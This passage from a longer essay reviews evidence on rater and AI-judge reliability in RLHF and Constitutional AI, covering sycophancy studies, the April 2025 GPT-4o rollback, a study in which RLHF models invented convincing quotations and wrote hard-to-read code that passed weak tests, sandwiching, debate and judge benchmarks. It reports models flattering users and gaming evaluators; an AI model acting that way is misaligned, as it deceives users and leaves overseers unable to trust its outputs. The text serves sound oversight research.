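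The more serious worry is that training could slow down moral change. Millions of people might hear today's consensus from the same few assistants, and later models might learn from what those people write. Nobody has shown that AI-feedback training has this effect, but researchers were still using Anthropic's 2022 labels in 2026 without asking the workers whether they had changed their minds. Ali and colleagues argue that safety judgements shift over time and that developers should keep reassessing whose views they use, although their study didn't follow raters over time.

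The best reply is that nobody has a reliable list of the moral truths that raters are missing. Replacing the raters' views with the designers' would only give the model the designers' blind spots instead, and an AI that claimed to be morally ahead of everyone would be hard to check. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose argument *Collective Constitutional AI* draws on, says the task is to find principles that "are widely held to be fair", through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. People can accept the result of such a process even if they disagree with it, provided they can revisit it.

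AI feedback is easier to update than human labels. A developer can rewrite a few sentences of a constitution, which anyone can read and criticise, and have the feedback model label the comparisons again, instead of hiring people to make tens of thousands of new choices. The new wording may have less effect than the developer hopes, because the feedback model's interpretation of words like "fair" or "harmful" still comes from text that people wrote in the past. Kyrychenko and colleagues also noted in 2025 that researchers had not yet established how far a constitutional model follows any specific principle.

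The reply is a good argument for fair and revisable procedures but a weaker one for the published scores. Gabriel's argument is about what makes principles acceptable to people who disagree, and a few crowdworkers' choices between two chatbots don't settle that. A fair procedure also doesn't show that a feedback model judges well. Researchers can ask a doctor to check an answer to a medical question, but for a contested moral question they would first have to agree on who the experts are.

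## Studies in which raters prefer wrong or misleading answers

Bai, Jones and colleagues told the workers in their April 2022 study that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest answer. The workers still often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. Anyone can check for this kind of error, whatever their moral views. The researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking, but they noted that a dead link is probably one of the simplest lies to debunk.

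The preference model that learned from these workers had a related weakness. The researchers tested it on pairs of answers already labeled as better and worse, and it chose the better one 86% of the time. (Another team had reported an average human score of 75% on the same test.) But in three pairs it chose the worse answer with high confidence. In each of these, the better answer was an admission of ignorance, and the worse one was thorough, well written and subtly misleading.

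In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the preference model strongly preferred a false answer to an admission of ignorance that suggested Google. The false answer cited an explanation supposedly found on a government website. It gave each state as many electors as it has members of the House of Representatives, put the national total at 270, and said that a candidate needs 250 to win. In fact each state gets two more electors for its senators, the total is 538, and a candidate needs 270.

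This example is weaker evidence about raters than it looks. Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading answer themselves, but the preference model was trained only on answers written by language models, which may have included nothing similar. Some people might also reasonably find "Google it" a poor answer. Training on the workers' choices made large models more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The workers seem to have generally rewarded honesty, but less reliably when a false answer was fluent and detailed.

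### Assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured which errors lower people's overall opinion of an answer. Crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error reduced the rating.

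Refusing a reasonable request lowered raters' scores the most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information the user had supplied) lowered them much less. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but only because fewer than 1% of the texts contained any.

Crowdworkers also supplied the error labels in this experiment, and they may have missed some errors. So in a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied how confident the answers sounded. They used a hidden instruction to have the model respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way. They also labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their labels with the crowdworkers'.

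The crowdworkers missed factual errors and inconsistencies, especially in assertive answers. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. This doesn't show that people reward assertiveness itself, since better answers may sound more confident. The comparison of error labels is more convincing, although the researchers who supplied the reference labels were also testing a hypothesis and describe their labels as not strictly unbiased.

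Asking raters about one quality at a time doesn't entirely solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. The workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although an off-topic answer can be true. A rater who dislikes an answer for one reason apparently finds other faults in it. Raters could similarly mark an unhelpful or curt answer as more harmful than it is.

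### Answers that agree with the user

People may also favour an answer because it agrees with them, and models that learn to exploit this are called sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's April 2022 data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer a worker would choose. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

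The researchers then tested the preference directly with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for comment. One answer agreed persuasively, and was chosen from 4,096 attempts because a preference model scored it highest. The other corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers, with no internet access, judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery can't explain their errors, because they weren't the ones who held the mistaken belief and they couldn't always tell which argument was sound.

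The same study tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, as in Constitutional AI. The model scored the persuasive false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Adding an explicit request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation made the model's judgments more accurate, so some of its errors came from what it rewarded rather than from a lack of knowledge.

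*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human preference data contributes less to sycophancy than many people assumed. The paper distinguishes agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. The researchers had a language model grade the answers, after finding that its verdicts matched people's about 92% of the time. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter.

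Votes from Chatbot Arena gave a less comforting result, a gap of 23.4 points on those invalid claims. In a third dataset, designed to capture diverse values, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to those claims. So raters' preference for agreement varies with who they are and what the researchers ask them to do.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

The persuasive answers in the misconception test came from a model instructed to be sycophantic. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether ordinary training would produce misleading answers without that instruction.

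The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 evaluators the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The answer key for the passages came from readers with no time limit. The key for the programs was a full set of tests, about 34 per problem.

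Each question-answering model was trained on one of two rewards, one designed to match people's verdicts on this task and the other to match votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. Real people made all the judgements below.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
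|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval is the share of all answers that evaluators considered correct. The middle figures are false positive rates, the share of wrong answers that evaluators considered correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The last column includes both wrong answers judged correct and correct answers judged wrong. The models' true accuracy barely changed. On the passages, random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the evaluators were not much better than chance before training and did worse than chance on one of the trained models.

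Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the evaluators' mistakes. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), and between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the models were trained. Wen and colleagues found that the trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence, such as quotations full of economic statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the three to five tests that a student typically tried.

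However, the training had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and that the reward models were never given the passages. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The model mostly had to guess, and the reward could only favour guesses that sounded good.

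Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose without a gain in accuracy, as it had in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. The original result may therefore depend on the older model as well as the missing text. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

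Wen and colleagues replied in the critique's LessWrong version that truncation is common in popular training software. They also said they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The original paper mentions neither point and presents its training as standard practice.

The human results are still informative about evaluators, however the model became so persuasive. People who had the whole passage and a financial reason to be right accepted many more wrong answers from one model than from another. This shows that approval can rise by several points while accuracy stays the same. But the figures are poor evidence that competent RLHF usually has this effect. When the model could find the right answer, training on general human preferences made it more accurate.

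The flawed version also resembles a situation that matters for scalable oversight. An overseer that can't see or understand the relevant evidence can only reward answers for seeming right, much like a reward model without the passage.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern using other measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the evaluator's top satisfaction rating, but unverified claims, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common on the paper's main benchmark.

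How often people accept wrong answers also depends heavily on the questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw answers without sources or explanations agreed with 78.2% of the incorrect ones and 67.2% of the correct ones. But the researchers had deliberately chosen hard questions, which fewer than half of people got right in a pilot, and they warn against generalising from this result.

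### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

Raters' approval misled OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's usual automated evaluations. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while the rest kept the old one. Such tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and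 style. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI released the model because its numbers were favourable, despite a few experts' vague unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. After seeing the model in use, OpenAI changed its standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

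OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone worked badly together. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

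This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it gives no figures for how much users preferred the update. OpenAI had no answer key and judged the model against its own published guidelines, which discourage sycophancy. Some users may sincerely have liked the new manner. Users were also rating replies to their own messages, including requests for deeply personal advice, and hired raters have less reason to enjoy flattery. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference when they accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice.

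Still, the side-by-side preferences in an A/B test are the same kind of evidence as a helpfulness Elo score. They favoured a model that its developer withdrew four days after the rollout began. The useful warning came from a few people who spent longer with the model and had a clearer idea of how it should behave.

### Raters who can check the sources

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the public on answers by models that search the web. Voters preferred longer answers and answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations had almost the same positive association with winning (a coefficient of 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). This closely resembles the 2022 finding on dead links, but it is only a correlation, and answers with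 many irrelevant citations may have had other attractions.

Researchers seem to have different tastes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, built a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of its comparisons, made by 102 researchers with access to the cited papers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while drawing on a wider range of sources raised an answer's chance by 1.8 points. Length made no significant difference. In a second, much smaller dataset, annotators with PhD-level training marked down answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

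These effects are small, and the two sites differ in their questions, models and formatting as well as in who votes. A preference for fewer citations also doesn't prove that anyone opened them. But the experts didn't share the public's preference for longer answers and more references, so at least some of the biases in rater scores probably shrink when raters know the subject and can look things up. Other studies give raters AI help with checking, though this work is more relevant to overseers than to scores.

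### From human feedback to AI feedback

Most of these studies concern human feedback and questions of fact. For a constitutional model, it matters whether the mistake happens in training, which can reward a misleading answer, or in evaluation, where the people comparing finished models can fail to notice that an answer is misleading. In RLHF, similar people judge answers at both stages, so a weakness for confident prose affects both the model and its score. AI-feedback training removes people from the first stage (for harmlessness, in Anthropic's version), but people still compare the finished models.

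The findings about raters at the second step therefore apply fully to models trained with AI feedback. A crowdworker who misses errors in assertive answers will miss them whether humans or an AI labelled the training data. Whether AI feedback makes a model more likely to produce such answers depends on the AI judge's preferences, and the evidence on those is mixed.

Hou and colleagues also gave the scientific comparisons to four open models. Two, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favoured longer answers, unlike the researchers. All four gave more weight than the researchers did to the variety of sources, although none could open a source to check it. The best AI judge that Zhao and colleagues tested agreed with the researchers' votes only 65.1% of the time. In the Tencent trial described earlier, GPT-3.5 favoured detailed, attractive answers that were wrong.

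The wording of the AI judge's instructions can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score answers using criteria that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained under the criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately with users 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained under the criteria that played them down. The team chose these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. But Anthropic's 2022 principles included some similar values, such as preferring what a "polite and friendly person" would say.

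Good rater scores are reasonable evidence that a model lacks faults that annoy people, such as the soothing boilerplate in Anthropic's over-trained models, because raters should prefer answers without them. The scores are much weaker evidence that a model lacks faults caused by a bias raters share with the AI judge, such as a preference for confident detail.

### Judging harm and judging truth

For many hostile prompts, harm is easier to judge than truth, because the rater can usually tell without research whether the model went along with the request. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The rater may not need to know whether harmful advice would work. The app in Anthropic's wifi example didn't exist, but the assistant still shouldn't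 have helped.

When harm depends on a fact the rater doesn't know, it is at least as hard to judge as truth. Suppose one model declines to discuss drug interactions and another answers fully but makes a dangerous mistake in 20% of its answers. Following Anthropic's December 2022 rule against evasion, raters choose the full answer 70% of the time when they see nothing wrong with it, and never when they notice a mistake. If they noticed every mistake, the model that answers would win 56% of comparisons and lead by about 42 Elo points. If they missed 70% of the mistakes, roughly the rate at which Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted wrong answers in one setting, it would win about 66% and lead by 114 points. The numbers are invented, but a harmlessness score could plausibly rise this way because raters overlooked harm.

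Other harms aren't visible in a single answer. A reply that validates a user's anger may look kind, but weeks of similar replies may do damage. Untrained raters may be particularly generous to such replies. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers rated supportive messages more favourably than trained experts did, with a median agreement between the two groups of only 0.33.

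Harmlessness also has no answer key, and most of these studies depended on one. Wen and colleagues could run a program against 34 tests. To check harmlessness, researchers would need experts with enough time to work out what would happen if somebody followed a response's advice.

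## Tests that score the overseer directly

Suppose a developer trains two copies of an assistant to answer questions about medicines, one with feedback from overseer X and the other with feedback from overseer Y. Both overseers mark down rude answers and obviously reckless advice. X also marks down subtly wrong doses, which Y misses. Crowdworkers comparing the two assistants can't spot the wrong doses either, so they split their votes evenly and the Elo difference is zero.

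Y's assistant could even score higher than X's. If Y also rewards polished writing, and crowdworkers choose its assistant 60% of the time, that assistant leads by about 70 points despite giving worse advice. Pharmacists might prefer X's assistant. Suppose 30% of the answers from Y's assistant contain a wrong dose, and pharmacists always reject those but otherwise like polish as much as the crowdworkers do, choosing Y's assistant 60% of the time. Y's assistant then wins only 42% of all comparisons, and X's leads by 56 points.

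A similar tie has occurred in practice, in an experiment with no raters who could be fooled. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured how often reward models pick the best of four answers, then used 17 of the reward models to train copies of one small language model. The copies trained with reward models that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% on the test did similarly well on average across nine benchmarks. Most exceptions involved a mismatch between the reward model and the language model. For example, a high-scoring reward model often failed to improve the language model if the two came from different base models.

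Accuracy mattered much more when the reward model picked the best of 16 finished answers, with no training involved. Across 113 reward models, the test score correlated with the results at 0.87 in that setting. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on an older benchmark went with worse results after training. Researchers therefore have to measure both the overseer's accuracy and the trained model's quality, because neither guarantees the other.

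### The 438 comparisons

The closest thing to a direct test in the Constitutional AI paper came before any training. Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the better of two answers at the end of a conversation, using 438 cases in which Anthropic's researchers had written the conversation and decided which answer was better. Of these, 221 came from an earlier project and covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models could already get well over 90% of them right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. In some of the new cases, the better answer was harmless and helpful, and the other was evasive.

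In the test, preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels scored both answers, while pretrained language models and helpful-only RLHF models answered a multiple-choice question. The larger language models did better, and writing out their reasoning first helped them significantly. Averaging over five chains of reasoning gave a small further gain. From these trends, the researchers expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to be competitive with the preference models.

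They also wrote that large language models might already be approaching crowdworkers at identifying harm. No crowdworkers took this test, but the suggestion may understate the models' ability. In the April 2022 study, the best preference model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the workers who had trained it did, so a language model close to that standard could already be better than a typical worker.

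The test also covered calibration. A feedback model is well calibrated if, when it gives an option a probability of 80%, that option is right about 80% of the time. The feedback model was reasonably well calibrated on the harder pairs. Bai and colleagues suspect this is why training on the probabilities worked much better than training on plain A-or-B labels. Calibration could also help people oversee the overseer, because they could concentrate on the cases where it was unsure. But the researchers could only check calibration where they had an answer.

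A second test, in an appendix, used crowdworkers' ratings as the answer key. Language models judged whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in 254 conversations. The researchers had kept only conversations that two people had both given the lowest possible harmfulness score or both given the highest, so people had found every case clear-cut.

The scaling trend is the paper's best evidence for claim 3, that the feedback model's judgements would stay correct where raters can't check. It is relevant to the requirement that a supervisor's ability keep up with that of the model it supervises. But the larger judges were tested on the same 438 pairs as the smaller ones. In real training, the model producing the answers also grows, and its mistakes should become harder to spot. A rising score on a fixed test therefore can't show whether the judge is improving faster or slower than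 the assistant. The researchers also knew the answer to every question, and the test provides little evidence about whether a far more capable supervisor would stay aligned with its developers' goals.

The answer key came from the same researchers as the feedback model's principles and the crowdworkers' instructions, so a model could score well partly by picking up Anthropic's preferences, such as its dislike of evasion.

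I think this objection is weaker for some purposes than it looks.

If a developer wants an AI to apply the developer's standards to more cases than its staff could read, the AI should match the staff's rankings. For claim 2, that the judgements were correct, the shared authorship matters most on contested questions, such as how much a refusal should explain, and hardly at all on whether to help someone break into a neighbour's wifi. Testing on a second set of pairs, written and ranked by people outside the company, would have been an easy way to measure how much the score depended on Anthropic's tastes.

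### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gets an independent check from people who know more than the raters. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to make it do a task reliably, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the result, ideally by comparing it with a model trained under their own supervision. If the method has failed, the non-experts revise it and try again. The aim is to find a method that works the first time, because nobody will be able to act as the expert when a model surpasses everyone.

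In Cotra's example, a group without medical training tries to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. They are not allowed to consult clinicians or medical textbooks. They might, for example, accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. Clinicians would then check how often that rule let bad advice through.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant but not retrain it, and published answers replaced the experts. One group answered questions from MMLU, a test covering many school, university and professional subjects. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had five minutes for a story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different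 100 without it.

| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored much higher than either the model alone or people working without it. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic, to restart the conversation and ask again, and to demand quotations they could find in the story.

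The figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth person from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, too high to count as non-experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't, though their accuracy hardly improved between the first half and the second.

The more worrying result is overconfidence. With the model's help, average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. On the 84 questions where the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted the model's false claims because they sounded plausible.

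Researchers could measure this overconfidence because they had an answer key. Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons also involve non-experts and a model, but nobody checked whether the task was beyond the workers, and no expert reviewed the result. In sandwiching, experts check whether the non-experts were right to be satisfied, while an Elo score is based only on the non-experts' satisfaction.

A person made every final decision in this experiment, though, so it didn't test AI feedback. It shows that a fallible model can help people reach better answers, which is encouraging for AI-assisted raters but provides little evidence about an AI that judges alone.

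*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to a more open-ended task, writing the requirements for a website. The user has a detailed site in mind but starts with a one-line request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform. The system breaks the job into small decisions and offers options, and the user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". The score is the share of the intended requirements that the finished document meets.

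When GPT-5 wrote the document, the score was 0.67, compared with 0.50 after an ordinary conversation. The study's headline gain of 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the score rose from 0.36 to 0.55. But Gemini had scored 0.46 with no conversation, and the gain from that baseline is 19%.

In the main experiment's 37 cases, language models acted as the user and the expert in place of humans. The expert model had the list of intended requirements and only had to look for matches. One hired non-expert worked through ten more cases, and the scores again rose as the interaction went on.

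Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions, which comes closer to AI-feedback training. When the reward depended only on how rarely the simulated user replied "don't care", the average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. When the reward also used the expert's evaluation, the score reached 0.559. The non-expert's reactions alone produced a little over a quarter of that gain. The differences are small and the users were simulated, but crowdworker votes can't provide this comparison.

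### Debate and weak-to-strong training

Some other research on scalable oversight measures how often a judge correctly answers questions whose answers the researchers already know. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes debate as a contest in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. The usual baseline is consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. If judges were right 60% of the time after consultancy and 75% after debate (invented figures), the extra 15 percentage points would be the benefit of having an opponent.

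In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, mistakes included. Researchers compare it with the weak supervisor and with the same strong model trained on correct labels, and report the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

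If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 78%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the share of the gap recovered is 18/30, or 60%. This measures the strong model rather than the supervisor. A high share means that the strong model didn't copy all of its supervisor's mistakes, but the supervisor may still have made many.

Judge accuracy and the share of the gap recovered both depend on an answer key, so they can't be compared with Elo scores, which reflect only which of two models people preferred. A 75% win rate converts to an Elo lead of 191 points, but applying that conversion to a debate judge who is right 75% of the time would be meaningless.

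These methods also remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### AI judges on questions with known answers

When the overseer is a model, researchers can give it pairs of answers and check its choices against an answer key. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built such a test, *JudgeBench*, from hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Because the same model wrote both answers, differences in style give a judge little help.

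Judges see each pair in both orders and fail that pair if they choose a different answer the second time. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once per pair and kept its answer would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with a detailed prompt. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had the best score in the paper, 80.9%.

The results don't fit well with the idea that checking an answer is easier than writing one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. However, the results varied by subject. GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics problems and judged 75% of the mathematics pairs correctly, but in coding it solved 74% of the problems and judged 60% of the pairs correctly.

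Tan and colleagues then built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and Claude's accuracy as a judge fell to 44.8%. Models seem especially bad at catching their own mistakes, which is a concern for Constitutional AI because the feedback model and the assistant are closely related. The fixed 438 comparisons couldn't measure this problem.

A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 62.3% when judging GPT-4o's answers, ahead of GPT-4o itself, although the model it was built from scored only 40.9% as a judge. This result is more encouraging for scalable oversight, because special training may let a weaker model check a stronger one. However, part of the reward model's advantage comes from the test's rules, since it rates each answer separately and can't lose marks for inconsistency.

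The strongest judges have improved a great deal since 2024. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists two scores per judge on each benchmark. Kimi-K3's scores on JudgeBench are 93.5 and 80.5, and even the lower one is about the same as o3-mini's. Smaller judges still do poorly. In *VERA* (2026), specially trained judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 57.2% and 62.1%. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge that relies on the similarity between texts did no better than chance on JudgeBench. Another judge in that study scored 58.1% on a benchmark by giving the same answer every time, which is a good reason to show each pair in both orders.

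JudgeBench comes closer to testing claim 3 than anything in the Constitutional AI paper. Many of its questions would be too hard for a crowdworker to answer in the time available, although Tan and colleagues didn't test any crowdworkers. The best AI judges now get most of them right. But the answer key covers only correctness, not harm. A judge can recognise that a dosage calculation is wrong without recognising that someone who relied on it would take too much of the drug.

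RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts covering six areas, including harm. In most areas, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. In 2025 the best reward model averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions. *JudgeProfile* gives two scores for Kimi-K3, 94.4 and 93.7.

The high safety scores are good evidence for claim 2 on familiar kinds of harm. They are less useful for claim 3, because the safety questions test whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, and Malik and colleagues deliberately took a conservative approach where users might disagree. For the factual accuracy key, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. The researchers only spot-checked the results, so the key could contain mistakes that both models made.

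Picking the better answer is also easier than finding everything wrong with one. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) asked models to find faulty steps in long chains of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually right when it reported a defect (81.7% precision), but it missed more than a third of the real defects (62.5% recall). GPT-5.4 did better, with both figures around 80%. Newer models will probably miss less, but an overseer with Opus's profile would resemble overseer Y, which is usually right about the flaws it reports but misses many others.

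*RankJudge* (2026) uses Elo scores to rank 21 AI judges on pairs of conversations. The researchers made one conversation in each pair unambiguously worse. Judges gain points for identifying it correctly, whereas assistants in Anthropic's comparisons gained points when their responses were preferred. The judges' scores span nearly 1,200 points and stay stable when the researchers change how they select the pairs.

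### A test that could separate the three claims

Questions about medicines would suit a test of AI feedback, because pharmacists should catch errors that crowdworkers miss. A pilot would have to confirm this. The researchers should also decide in advance what to do if a crowdworker turns out to be a nurse. Bowman and colleagues dropped people after seeing their scores, and a rule set in advance would avoid the need for that.

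The feedback model should be no more capable than the assistant it trains. Otherwise, a good result might only mean that a stronger model had passed on its knowledge. The feedback model compares pairs of the assistant's answers under a single principle, such as choosing the answer less likely to harm someone who follows it. Crowdworkers and pharmacists separately label the same pairs under the same instruction. The researchers then train three otherwise identical assistants, one on each set of labels, and do not use the pharmacists' labels for the other two.

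Crowdworkers and pharmacists compare the finished assistants on new questions, without knowing which assistant wrote which answer. Pharmacists also mark each answer as safe or unsafe on its own, so the result doesn't depend on how bad the other answer was.

The feedback model's labels need a separate check. The researchers pick 200 pairs that crowdworkers usually judge correctly and 200 that they don't, treating the pharmacists' labels as the correct answers. A fresh group of crowdworkers should confirm the split, because some pairs will look hard only because a few people guessed badly. Many of the pairs should come from late in training, when the assistant has had time to learn what the feedback model misses.

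Three experts should judge each pair, as three lawyers graded each sampled answer in *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work. The experts would make 1,200 judgements in total, which would take about 100 hours at five minutes each. If the feedback model is right on 75% of the 200 hard pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, which is small enough to rule out guessing.

The main outcomes would separate the claims as follows, where the rival is the assistant trained on crowdworkers' labels:

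| Crowdworkers prefer | AI labels on pairs crowdworkers can judge | AI labels on pairs they can't | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-feedback assistant | Mostly right | Mostly right | 1, 2 and 3 |
| AI-feedback assistant | Mostly right | Near chance | 1, and 2 for visible harms |
| AI-feedback assistant | Near chance | Near chance | 1 only |
| Rival | Mostly right | Mostly right | 2 and 3, but not 1 |

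With only crowdworkers' votes, the first three rows would look identical and the fourth would look like a failure of AI feedback. The pharmacists also need to choose between the two assistants, because accurate labels don't guarantee a good model. Their choice would show whether the AI's labels trained a safer assistant than people's labels did under the same rule, which Anthropic's 2022 comparison couldn't establish. The assistant trained on pharmacists' labels would show how much better the others could have been.

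The researchers should report how often the overseer wrongly passes answers and how often it wrongly fails them, because a single agreement figure would hide the difference. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared AI judges with legal experts and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts about equally well. But Gemini wrongly failed answers about three times as often as it wrongly passed them, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced. For answers about medicines, passing a dangerous one is usually the worse mistake.

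Pharmacists will sometimes disagree even when none of them has made a mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current oversight protocols assume a person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly, when experts may still disagree about some parts. The researchers could report the pairs on which pharmacists disagree separately instead of forcing a majority verdict. Even the best outcome would support claim 3 only for answers that pharmacists can check. Repeating the test with feedback models progressively weaker than the assistant would show how quickly accuracy falls as the gap widens. This would give some basis for predicting what happens when no expert can check the answers.

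## Behavioural tests outside ordinary conversation

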